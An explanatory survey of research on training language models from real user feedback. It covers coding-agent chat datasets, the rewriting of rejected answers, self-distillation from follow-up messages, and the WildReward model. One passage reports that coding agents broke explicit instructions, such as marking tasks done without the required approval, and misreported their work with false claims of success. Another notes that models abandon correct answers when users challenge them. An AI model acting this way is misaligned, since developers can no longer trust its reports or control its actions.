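Programmers have filled part of this gap by publishing their own sessions. For *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. The developers had saved their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory and stored them in public code repositories. They rarely described the whole task at the start. Most refined an initial outline message by message as they saw what the assistant produced. Two-thirds of the repositories had only one contributor, so the data reflects personal projects more than work in large teams.

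About 16% of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat data come from the repository of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. Developers who threw away all the agent's work never uploaded their logs, which biases the data towards success. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids this bias by including sessions that ended in errors or produced code nobody accepted. It covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories, but nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *TraceLab* (2026) covers both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but it was made to study the load that agents place on servers. According to *AgentLogs*, the prompts and the agents' output were removed before publication, so researchers can't use it to study how users reacted.

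Two of these studies measured how often users object to what an agent does:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code sessions | The user interrupts the agent while it works | 4.5% of turns |
| | The user corrects, rejects or reports a failure afterwards | 45.7% of turns |
| | The agent stops to ask a question | about 3% of turns |
| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, editor sessions | Breakdowns that the user's objections make visible | 13.2 per 100 turns |
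| *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, command-line sessions | The same | 5.1 per 100 turns |

The 45.7% and the 5.1 measure different things, although most of the command-line sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* come from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues label each message separately, and their "correction" category includes changes of direction, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". They therefore count as an objection to the agent a change of plan that Jin and colleagues would have classed as a new request. Their labelling model, a small version of Qwen, also agreed with human experts only 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts breakdowns, and one breakdown can draw several complaints. It also dropped almost half of the candidate breakdowns after a second check, because the conversation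 didn't support them.

The 45.7% figure includes people who changed their minds, and the 5.1 figure leaves out problems that developers fixed themselves without mentioning them, so neither is simply the rate at which agents fail. A company that scored answers using one definition would penalise a very different set of answers than if it used the other.

Interruptions are no easier to interpret. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off just after the agent tried to move from planning to execution, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Some of those users had presumably spotted a bad plan, but others may have read a reasonable one and realised they wanted something else.

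Of the 16,118 breakdowns in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 38% involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, for example by marking a task as done without the approval the developer had asked for. In 27% the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, often by claiming a success that the developer contradicted in the next message. Faulty code accounted for 18%, and a breakdown could belong to more than one group. Automatic tests are good at catching faulty code but would miss many of the other problems, which supports the case for training on real traces. Between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate of breakdowns fell, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. The researchers suggest that training may reward working code more than following instructions and reporting honestly. The trend fits that explanation,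 but the mix of products and users also changed over those months.

It is much harder to tell from the logs whether a correction worked. Only 9% of the breakdowns reached a visible resolution within the session, perhaps because people seldom report that something now works. In 91% of those resolved cases, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues also found that developers often open a new chat to clear the assistant's context and then continue the same task. The user's verdict on the last answer in one trace may therefore be in the first message of the next.

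## Rewriting answers that users rejected: two experiments

A complaint often contains the information needed to improve an answer. In the invented session about the sales report, the programmer objected that the page showed yesterday's totals. A developer could give a model the original request, the rejected answer and this complaint, and ask for the answer the programmer should have received, perhaps a faster database query that keeps the totals current. The developer could then train the model to give the rewritten answer straight away.

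The training example leaves out the complaint, so the model has to learn to anticipate it. This is useful if a competent assistant should have foreseen the problem, as with the outdated totals, but harmful if the follow-up contains something nobody could have guessed. For example, if the developer mistook the programmer's later change of plan for a complaint, the model would learn to answer requests for a faster page with an overnight email.

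Two studies tested the idea on real conversations in 2025. Liu and colleagues found that the content of users' complaints helped on one test and hurt on another. Jin and colleagues at Meta reported large gains.

### An earlier claim: learning from praise

Both studies followed a more basic attempt to learn from logs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used Mixtral, an open model, to search LMSYS-Chat-1M for feedback. It extracted 173,859 examples, with about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. In a sample that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, only 58 of the 134 passages Mixtral marked as feedback matched the hand labels.

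The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 answers that users appeared to have liked. The largest, Mistral-7B, had previously been trained only to continue text. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 77% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 78% of the time.

Almost any chat data would help a model with no chat training, so the comparison with a control matters more here than the comparison with the original model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Mistral on the same number of randomly chosen chats. GPT-4 preferred that copy to the original model 75% of the time, so choosing answers that drew praise added about three points. The difference was four points with one reward model as the judge and six with another. The researchers then trained the first copy to avoid answers that had drawn complaints, and GPT-4 preferred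 it to the original 79% of the time, up from 78%.

This method uses only whether the feedback is positive or negative. A user who writes "i said 2000 + word" has explained what was wrong with the essay, but the training would treat the message the same as "wrong".

### Liu and colleagues: a stronger model rewrites the answers

Liu and colleagues wanted to use the content as well. They took answers from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M that had apparently drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each. It wrote one from the request, the rejected answer and the complaint, and the other from the request alone. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models in the logs, so either replacement would probably be better than the original. Comparing the two replacements shows whether including the rejected answer and the complaint helps.

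They fine-tuned two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the replacements, using 20,000 conversations for each version and repeating each run five times. As a further control, they trained on fresh answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 then graded the models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short, hand-written questions, each with a follow-up, and is scored out of 10. WildBench has 1,024 harder requests from real WildChat users, about five times as long on average, and its scores can fall below zero. The researchers used 500 of the requests to save money.

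| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.01 |
| LMSYS, random requests, fresh answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.90 | 49.02 |
| LMSYS, rejected answers, fresh replacements | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.65 | 48.97 |
| LMSYS, rejected answers, rewrites using the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.47 | 41.47 |
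| WildChat, random requests, fresh answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| WildChat, rejected answers, fresh replacements | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| WildChat, rejected answers, rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

With WildChat data, using the users' complaints raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 and Mistral's from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, it lowered Mistral's score from 51.66 to 31.80 and Vicuna's from 27.97 to 23.38, which is below Vicuna's score with no further training. With LMSYS data, the changes were smaller but in the same directions, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score stayed the same.

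Mistral's large gains came mostly from imitating GPT-4o-mini. It did best on WildBench after training on new answers to random requests, with no feedback. Requests that had drawn complaints weren't reliably better for training than random ones. They helped Vicuna on MT-Bench, hurt Mistral there, and gave no advantage on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues also tried the 2024 approach of encouraging answers that users praised and discouraging those they complained about. This left Vicuna's MT-Bench score almost unchanged, at 6.09 or 6.15 depending on the dataset, and lowered its WildBench score to 21.33 or 24.29. Mistral's MT-Bench score improved, but less than it did when Mistral imitated GPT-4o-mini.

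The researchers suggest two explanations for the split. Training on known failures may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or WildBench requests may already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

The second explanation fits another of their results. They had a reward model compare the rewrites with the fresh answers. When it was given only the original request, it rated the rewrite higher in just 9% of WildChat cases and 19% of LMSYS cases. When it was also given the user's complaint, the figures rose to 44% and 48%. The rewrites took account of the complaints but suited the original request less well, and the original request is what the model is given in training and on a test.

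Two features of the setup may have made this worse. GPT-4o-mini started each rewrite from a weaker model's answer and may have kept too much of it. It had also been used to identify the complaints, and it often misclassified other messages as feedback. Such an error does little damage to an answer written from scratch without the follow-up, but a model rewriting an answer will try to work the unrelated message into it. The study did not measure how much either problem contributed.

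### Jin and colleagues: the model rewrites its own answers

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, on English WildChat conversations. They dropped users with fewer than three conversations, who reveal too little, and users with more than 100, who are often programs. They then used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback.

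To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. Users' complaints about ChatGPT's answers therefore follow Llama answers that those users never saw, and some of the complaints may not apply.

The researchers also had a language model read each user's messages and list up to five points about the kind of answers that person likes. They call this list a *persona*. It might include a preference for statistics and concrete evidence, or for short answers in plain language.

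The first method, *user-guided rewrites*, has five steps:

1. GPT-4o picks out follow-ups in which the user tries the same request again and gives some feedback.
2. Llama revises its earlier answer in light of the follow-up. Its instructions are to keep the answer to a similar length unless the user wants more, to follow safety rules whatever the user suggests, and not to mention the feedback.
3. A reward model that can see the persona scores both answers. The researchers discard the rewrite if it scores below the original.
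4. They also discard pairs in which the original is short or scores very badly, and pairs whose scores are far apart. They regard all of these as signs of an unclear request.
5. Llama trains on the remaining preference pairs, with the rewrite as the preferred answer.

The filter in step 4 can remove useful examples, because a large gap in scores can mean either that the request was vague or that the complaint led to a big improvement.

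Despite the approach's name, step 5 uses Direct Preference Optimization, with the persona added to the context. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{u,i}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{u,i}^{+}\mid x_{u,i},p_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{u,i}^{+}\mid x_{u,i},p_u)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_{u,i}^{-}\mid x_{u,i},p_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{u,i}^{-}\mid x_{u,i},p_u)}\right]\right)\right]$$

- $u$ is a user, $i$ is one training example from that user, and $\mathbb{E}_{u,i}$ is the average over all of them.
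- $x_{u,i}$ is the conversation up to and including the request. It does not contain the complaint.
- $p_u$ is the user's persona.
- $y_{u,i}^{+}$ is the rewrite, and $y_{u,i}^{-}$ is the original answer.
- $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its frozen starting copy, with $\beta$ and $\sigma$ as in the original formula.

At the start, π and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so both logarithms inside the square brackets are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the brackets contain log 2 + log 2, or about 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.626.

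The persona $p_u$ matters when users disagree. Suppose two people ask the same question, and one complains that the answer is too long while the other wants more detail. The persona lets the model learn to give each kind of user a different answer, when their examples would otherwise conflict. It also makes complaints easier to anticipate, because a persona that mentions short answers hints that the user will object to a long one.

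### Learning from requests that drew no complaint

The second method, *user-based rewards*, covers requests that users didn't follow up on. Llama generates 64 answers to each request, and the reward model scores them. Both models are given the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, and Llama trains on it with the same loss. Llama generates new answers as training proceeds, so the data stays on-policy.

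### Results beside their controls

Jin and colleagues built a test from 100 WildChat users. They held back each person's last five conversations and used the earlier ones to write a persona. For every turn in the held-back conversations, they gave OpenAI's o3 model the persona and had it predict whether the user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one. A score of 52.0 means o3 chose the new answer 52% of the time. They also ran two standard tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, which use no user history, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

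| Training | User-based test | User-based test, model given a persona | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 31.3 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0 | 54.9 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 47.9 | 48.4 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 51.3 | 52.5 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

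User-guided rewrites raised the score on the user-based test by 19.5 points. The score rose by 13.8 points in the control, where Llama answered again without seeing its old answer or the complaint. The complaint accounts for the other 5.7 points, or 7.6 when the models also received a persona during the test. Much of the shared gain probably comes from the reward model, which picks the better of two answers in both cases.

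The advantage was largest on first requests, where user-guided rewrites scored 57.0 against 47.2 for the control. On later turns they scored 49.9 against 45.9. The training is meant to teach the model to anticipate complaints, so one would hope for a larger advantage on first requests.

On the standard tests, the complaint made almost no difference. It added 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard.

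Training with user-based rewards raised Llama's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 20.9% to 77.9%. Rewards that ignored the user raised it to 77.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from training against a reward model. Without the length adjustment, the gap between the two was ten points (83.4% against 73.3%), which suggests that the persona version won partly by writing more. The persona helped more clearly on the user-based test, adding 3.4 points overall and 8.3 when o3 judged only how well answers suited the user.

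Ten people also judged 50 turns each. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons, and preferred the model trained with user-based rewards to the original Llama in 74.0%. They did not compare either model with its control, so the results support the training as a whole but can't show that people noticed the contribution of the complaints or the personas.

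### Simulated complaints about mathematics

Jin and colleagues found no public collection of real users discussing difficult reasoning problems, so they made one. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step of a mathematical argument as right or wrong. A simulated user pointed to the first bad step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and Llama revised the solution. Training on the resulting pairs, without personas, improved all four reasoning tests:

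| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva (mathematics) | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| Average | 26.5 | 31.8 |

The gain outside mathematics is encouraging because all the training conversations were about maths. But this experiment had no control in which Llama rewrote the solutions without the comments, so the table doesn't show how much the comments contributed. The comments were also unusually good, because human annotators had already found the first mistake, which a typical user stuck on a problem couldn't do reliably.

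### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Neither study found much benefit from the complaints on standard tests, which aren't tailored to a particular user, apart from Liu and colleagues' gains on MT-Bench. Jin and colleagues found their clearest gain on a test that rewards answers for suiting one person, which makes sense because complaints often reflect personal preferences.

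Filtering is another likely reason. When Jin and colleagues trained on user-guided rewrites, the user-based score rose by 2.5 points without a filter and 23.4 with one. The average of the two standard tests rose by 3.3 points without the filter and 17.7 with it. (The main results imply different gains for the filtered version, 22.4 and 22.1 points respectively.) Liu and colleagues describe no comparable filter on their rewrites, so their setup was closer to the unfiltered version.

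Rewrites need some checking. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests how models respond to a series of feedback messages, found that many revisions ignore the feedback and that others fix the stated problem but break something that was right before. The evidence from the filter is inconclusive, because it also helped rewrites made without any complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a different method and reported gains from raw WildChat conversations.

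The two experiments also trained their models differently. Liu and colleagues had theirs imitate the rewrites, whereas Jin and colleagues used preference pairs. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the preferred answers alone, it did worse than when trained on the pairs, with both of their methods and on both kinds of test. They argue that imitation shows the model good answers but not how they differ from bad ones.

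Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *DRIFT*. They took about 11,000 WildChat answers that users had complained about and had the model in training write a new answer to each prompt, given the complaint. They then trained the model to prefer the new answer to the original. Over two rounds, the WildBench score rose from 48.66 to 51.69 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55.08 to 58.30 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These gains are modest, but they came on the test where imitation had failed, and without a reward model to filter the pairs.

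For comparison, they replaced the answers users had rejected with the model's own first attempts. The two models' scores fell to 46.17 and 51.38. Answers that real users disliked therefore seem useful as examples of what to avoid. The experiment provides less evidence about the value of what the complaints said, because the preferred answers drew on the complaints in both versions.

The choice of rewriter may also matter. Liu and colleagues' fresh answers came from GPT-4o-mini, which could often supply what a weaker model had missed without needing the user's complaint. Jin and colleagues had Llama rewrite its own answers, so a fresh attempt was likely to repeat the mistake unless the complaint pointed it out.

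The range of users is a less convincing explanation, because Liu and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations from large public collections and are unlikely to have had too few users. There is still good evidence for collecting data from many users. Jin and colleagues trained one model on rewrites from 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from 10, and the larger group gave better results. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *WildReward* that a reward model trained on WildChat feedback improved as the number of users grew.

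### Can a model judge the rewrites?

All the scores in the tables above, except accuracy on the reasoning tests, depend on a language model's judgment. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such judges undervalue corrections, and that this is why Liu and colleagues found feedback unhelpful.

Two models revised answers that real users had complained about, both with and without seeing the complaint. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 53% and 26% of the time. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each pair of revisions without seeing the complaint, it more often chose the one written without the complaint.

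When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. The judge seemed to favour general polish, such as better formatting, over the specific correction. A developer who filtered rewrites using a reward model with the same bias would also discard some of the most useful ones.

This is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues' direct comparison of rewrites and fresh answers. It explains their training results less well. GPT-4 graded both tests, so a simple bias against corrections should have lowered the models' scores on both, but using complaints in training helped on one.

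The evidence is limited because a check for whether an answer deals with a complaint favours a model that has seen the complaint. On the real conversations, the automatic check also agreed poorly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on a second set of answers, into which the researchers had inserted known errors. In one example, they removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account. On that set, telling the models how to fix the error raised the share of successful revisions from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 49.2% to 80.8% for Qwen. These experiments only revised answers and did not train any model.

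Don-Yehiya and colleagues also judged that only 47.9% of the real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal need. Rewriting the recipe helps that user, but a general model trained on the rewrite would start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Jin and colleagues' personas offer a way to learn from such messages. Liu and colleagues' models had no information about the user, so they could only learn such a rewrite as the standard answer.

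### Experiments nobody has run

Neither study asked the people who had complained whether the new answers were better. WildChat's users are anonymous, so researchers can't go back to them, but a company could show the new answers to its own customers. Neither study tested filtering, preference training and personas separately by switching each on and off while training the same model on the same complaints. That experiment would show which of the differences matters. Jin and colleagues expect large gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its latest conversations, but they worked only with a fixed collection of old ones.

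Users may also be complaining less. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Users retried or revised an earlier request in only 2.9% of their messages, compared with about 31% in the WildChat count. Part of the drop comes from the labels, because the new study put 57% of messages in a separate category for those that build on an earlier task.

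The participants also wrote private notes on each answer, which can include complaints that their follow-up messages leave out. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. In a note, the traveller called it generic and said it overlooked the conference they were attending. Their next message to the model asked only for a more structured breakdown, so a rewrite based on that message would improve the layout but still overlook the conference.

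## Scoring an answer by the user's next message

Rewriting needs a new and better answer for every complaint. A developer can instead use the follow-up to score the answer that drew it, and make similar answers more or less likely. This is difficult because the follow-up is a single message, while the answer may run to hundreds of words. In the invented session, the agent would have read the report's code, found the slow query, stored a copy of the results and announced success before the programmer complained that the page showed yesterday's totals. Only the stored copy was a mistake, but training that marks down all of this work would also discourage the agent from reading the code first.

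Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem, and it is worse for agents than for chatbots. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports an average of 99.3 tool calls in agent sessions with several user messages, compared with 9.6 in sessions with only one.

Three methods from 2026 assign credit at different scales. Kleine Buening and colleagues score each token. WildReward, by Peng and colleagues, scores each answer as a whole. Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment, designed for agents, gives one score to everything the agent did between two user messages.

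### Self-distillation: a score for every token

*Distillation* trains one model (the student) to match the probabilities that another, usually stronger, model (the teacher) gives to each token. In *self-distillation*, the same model is both student and teacher, but only the teacher is given extra information, which here is the user's follow-up.

The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues starts from the triples (x, y, o), where x is the history, y the answer and o the next user message. The model reads its answer twice, once after x alone and once after x and o together. It writes nothing new. Each reading gives a probability for every token of the existing answer, and the token's *advantage* is the log of the ratio between them:

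$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position i and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. A negative advantage means the token looks worse in hindsight, so training makes it less likely.

One of the researchers' examples starts from the question "Is water wet?" Suppose the model answers, "Great question! Yes, water is wet," and the user asks it to leave out the praise. With invented wording and probabilities, the scores might be:

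| Token | Probability before the follow-up | Probability in hindsight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| question | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Nearly all the blame falls on "Great". The next word, "question", is part of the same unwanted phrase but gets little blame, because it is still a likely continuation once an answer has begun with "Great". The factual part of the answer hardly changes.

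### The loss and the policy gradient

Training brings the model's ordinary probabilities closer to its hindsight probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big)\right]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The bar on $\bar\pi$ means training treats the hindsight probabilities as a fixed target.

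Suppose the model could also have written "Yes" (0.30 before the follow-up, 0.75 in hindsight) or "It" (0.10 and 0.20) at the first position in the example. Their advantages are +0.92 and +0.69. The average of all three advantages, weighted by the original probabilities, is 0.6 × (−2.48) + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.69, or about −1.15. The divergence at this position is the negative of that average, 1.15, so reducing the loss moves probability away from "Great" and towards the other two.

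Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss equals, on average,

$$-\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

for an answer that the model itself wrote. This is the form of a *policy gradient*, the standard update in reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage. A typical reward gives every token in the answer the same advantage, whereas self-distillation gives each token its own. It also needs no reward model and no alternative answers.

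The equivalence holds only if the current model wrote the answers. The answers in WildChat came from OpenAI's models, so the update is biased. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo would write a certain word half the time, but the model in training would write it only 1% of the time. That example should have a weight of 0.02, so without a correction it counts fifty times too much. The correction requires the token probabilities from OpenAI's models, which aren't in the logs. The researchers tried estimating them with a model fine-tuned on the logged answers, but this made little difference in early experiments. The method does at least score the answer the user was reacting to, whereas WildChat's users never saw Jin and colleagues' rewritten answers.

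### The idealised link to a hidden reward

Under strong assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect the advantage to a reward that the user never states. They assume that users tend to choose follow-ups that serve them well:

$$p(o\mid x,y)=\frac{p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}$$

In this formula, r is the hidden reward from continuing the conversation with message o, p(o | x) is how likely that message was before the answer, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. They also assume that a model given the follow-up acts like a perfect Bayesian reasoner, who works out which answer probably led to that message. The advantage of a whole answer, averaged over possible follow-ups, is then

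$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

Without the last term, a higher advantage would therefore mean a higher reward. But Z also depends on the answer, so this term can cancel the differences in reward. Suppose a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability, and users always reply "thanks" to the good one and "wrong" to the bad one. A Bayesian reasoner who sees "wrong" becomes certain that the answer was the bad one. The bad answer's probability doubles from 0.5 to 1, which gives it an advantage of log 2, the same as the good answer gets after "thanks".

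In practice, the method avoids this because language models treat the follow-up more as an instruction than as evidence about the earlier answer. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, Qwen3-8B gave lower probabilities to words such as "Hey" and "Quick". A Bayesian reasoner would have raised those probabilities, because the request implies that the draft was informal. The derivation is therefore weak support for the method, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

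### Results from 14,000 conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, about 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected from WildChat because users seemed to complain, correct the model or ask for revisions. The selection keeps roughly 3% of WildChat. It yielded about 50,000 triples, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used to train four models, two from the Qwen3 family and two versions of Olmo3-7B. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations:

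| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts in maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

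Training on selected conversations improved all five scores. Training on random ones produced smaller gains on three tests and slight losses on the other two, so the evidence that raw logs help is weak. It is still encouraging that the losses were small, since unfiltered complaints could have lowered the scores much more.

Qwen3-4B's scores changed more, rising from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval and from 81.9 to 83.2 on IFEval but falling from 9.0 to 7.8 on ArenaHard's hard prompts. The Olmo models improved consistently, though often modestly. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, because many of the answers came from weaker models and had disappointed their users. With self-distillation, a model can learn from a bad answer because the training can lower the probability of the bad parts.

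Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models use follow-ups less reliably, which might explain the fall on hard prompts. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest another possible cause in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model full solutions to maths problems, its average use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8. Self-distillation then taught the model this confident style for problems where it had no solution to read, and its score on a hard maths test fell by about 40%. Users seldom supply full solutions, so the effect in WildChat is probably much weaker. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that self-distillation on maths raised one maths score from 32.7% to 56.4% but worsened performance on some other subjects.

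### Learning one user's preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether the method could adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly text, and trained on the user's replies as they came in. A judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 replies and more than 95% after 200. These win rates matched or beat those of the original model with the user's tastes described in its prompt. In another run, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 replies, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

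A third test introduced three compatible preferences 500 replies apart: no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. Qwen3-8B learned each one without losing the earlier ones. The abstract for the paper's ICML 2026 conference version emphasizes this kind of adaptation and doesn't mention the benchmark gains.

These simulated users were unusually helpful. They were instructed to comment only on the preferences in their profile, and the same language model served as both user and judge in each test. The judge also had to ignore whether the answers were factually correct, so a model that learned to please the user with errors would not have scored lower for them.

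Token scores may also work better alongside a score for the whole answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent for simulated students, teaching assistants and teachers. A judge model turned each useful correction into a short hint, and the agent's answer was rescored with that hint in place of the full follow-up. The agent needed an average of 29.7 sessions before its first answers satisfied the users when trained on token scores alone, 14.1 with one score per answer, and 10.3 with both. Most replies don't contain a usable correction, so the scores for whole answers cover many more turns. Wang and colleagues also had to cap the token scores because some were extreme enough to destabilise training.

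### Irrelevant, mistaken and missing follow-ups

If the user changes the subject, the follow-up should leave the old answer's score unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the token scores for 24 interactions, some with relevant follow-ups and some with unrelated ones. In one, the user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, and the scores stayed close to zero throughout the email. Unrelated messages sometimes produced slightly positive scores, mainly on tokens the model had predicted with low confidence, as if moving on were mild approval. The invented programmer's change of plan would be a harder test, because it concerns the same report.

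A user who wrongly rejects a correct answer is more of a problem. The method has no independent check, so it protects the correct answer only if the model still gives that answer a high probability after reading the complaint. Language models often give in. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging models without offering an alternative answer made them abandon correct answers but didn't help them repair wrong ones. An unfounded "that's wrong" could therefore lower the probability of a correct fact without pointing to a better answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between giving in and correcting real mistakes depends on how much a model can write before it answers. During rescoring the model writes nothing, which may make it more likely to give in.

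Scores can also mislead when a user partly agrees with an answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems, using another model's comments in place of user messages. When the comments repeated the correct steps and replaced the first wrong one, the negative scores fell on the error. When a comment marked a step as correct without repeating it, the step's tokens still received mildly negative scores. A complete solution using a different method lowered scores throughout, even when the model's own solution was right, because the wording differed. A user who pastes in their own version of a paragraph may have the same effect.

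A user's next message may also reflect their own needs accurately but not other people's, as with the vegan pasta recipe that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. The method can't learn from the last answer in any conversation, because without another user message there is no triple. It therefore learns nothing from the many WildChat conversations that ended after one answer.

### WildReward: a score for the whole answer

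Peng and colleagues trained WildReward to predict how satisfied a user would be with a whole answer, rather than to locate the mistake within it. They then used its scores to train other models. WildReward can also score answers that no user has seen.

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-ups from the larger WildChat-4.8M release. It marked about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. For the full dataset they used five categories, adding *positive engagement* for users who build on an answer with evident interest. They discarded the neutral cases and gave the others scores from 1 to 4:

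1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error.
3. The user engages positively.
4. The user is clearly satisfied.

Neutral messages could also become positive if they closely resembled a message with positive feedback within two turns. This added about 12,310 examples. The dataset has about 186,000 labelled answers in total.

WildReward learns from these labels by *ordinal regression*, which uses their order without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each answer it estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities:

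$$R=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(\text{label}>k)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the user pointed out an error (label 2), training would lower the second probability in particular, because the label wasn't above 2.

The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the correct answer regardless of length or style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older test, WildReward scored 86.0%, compared with the best score of 95.1%.

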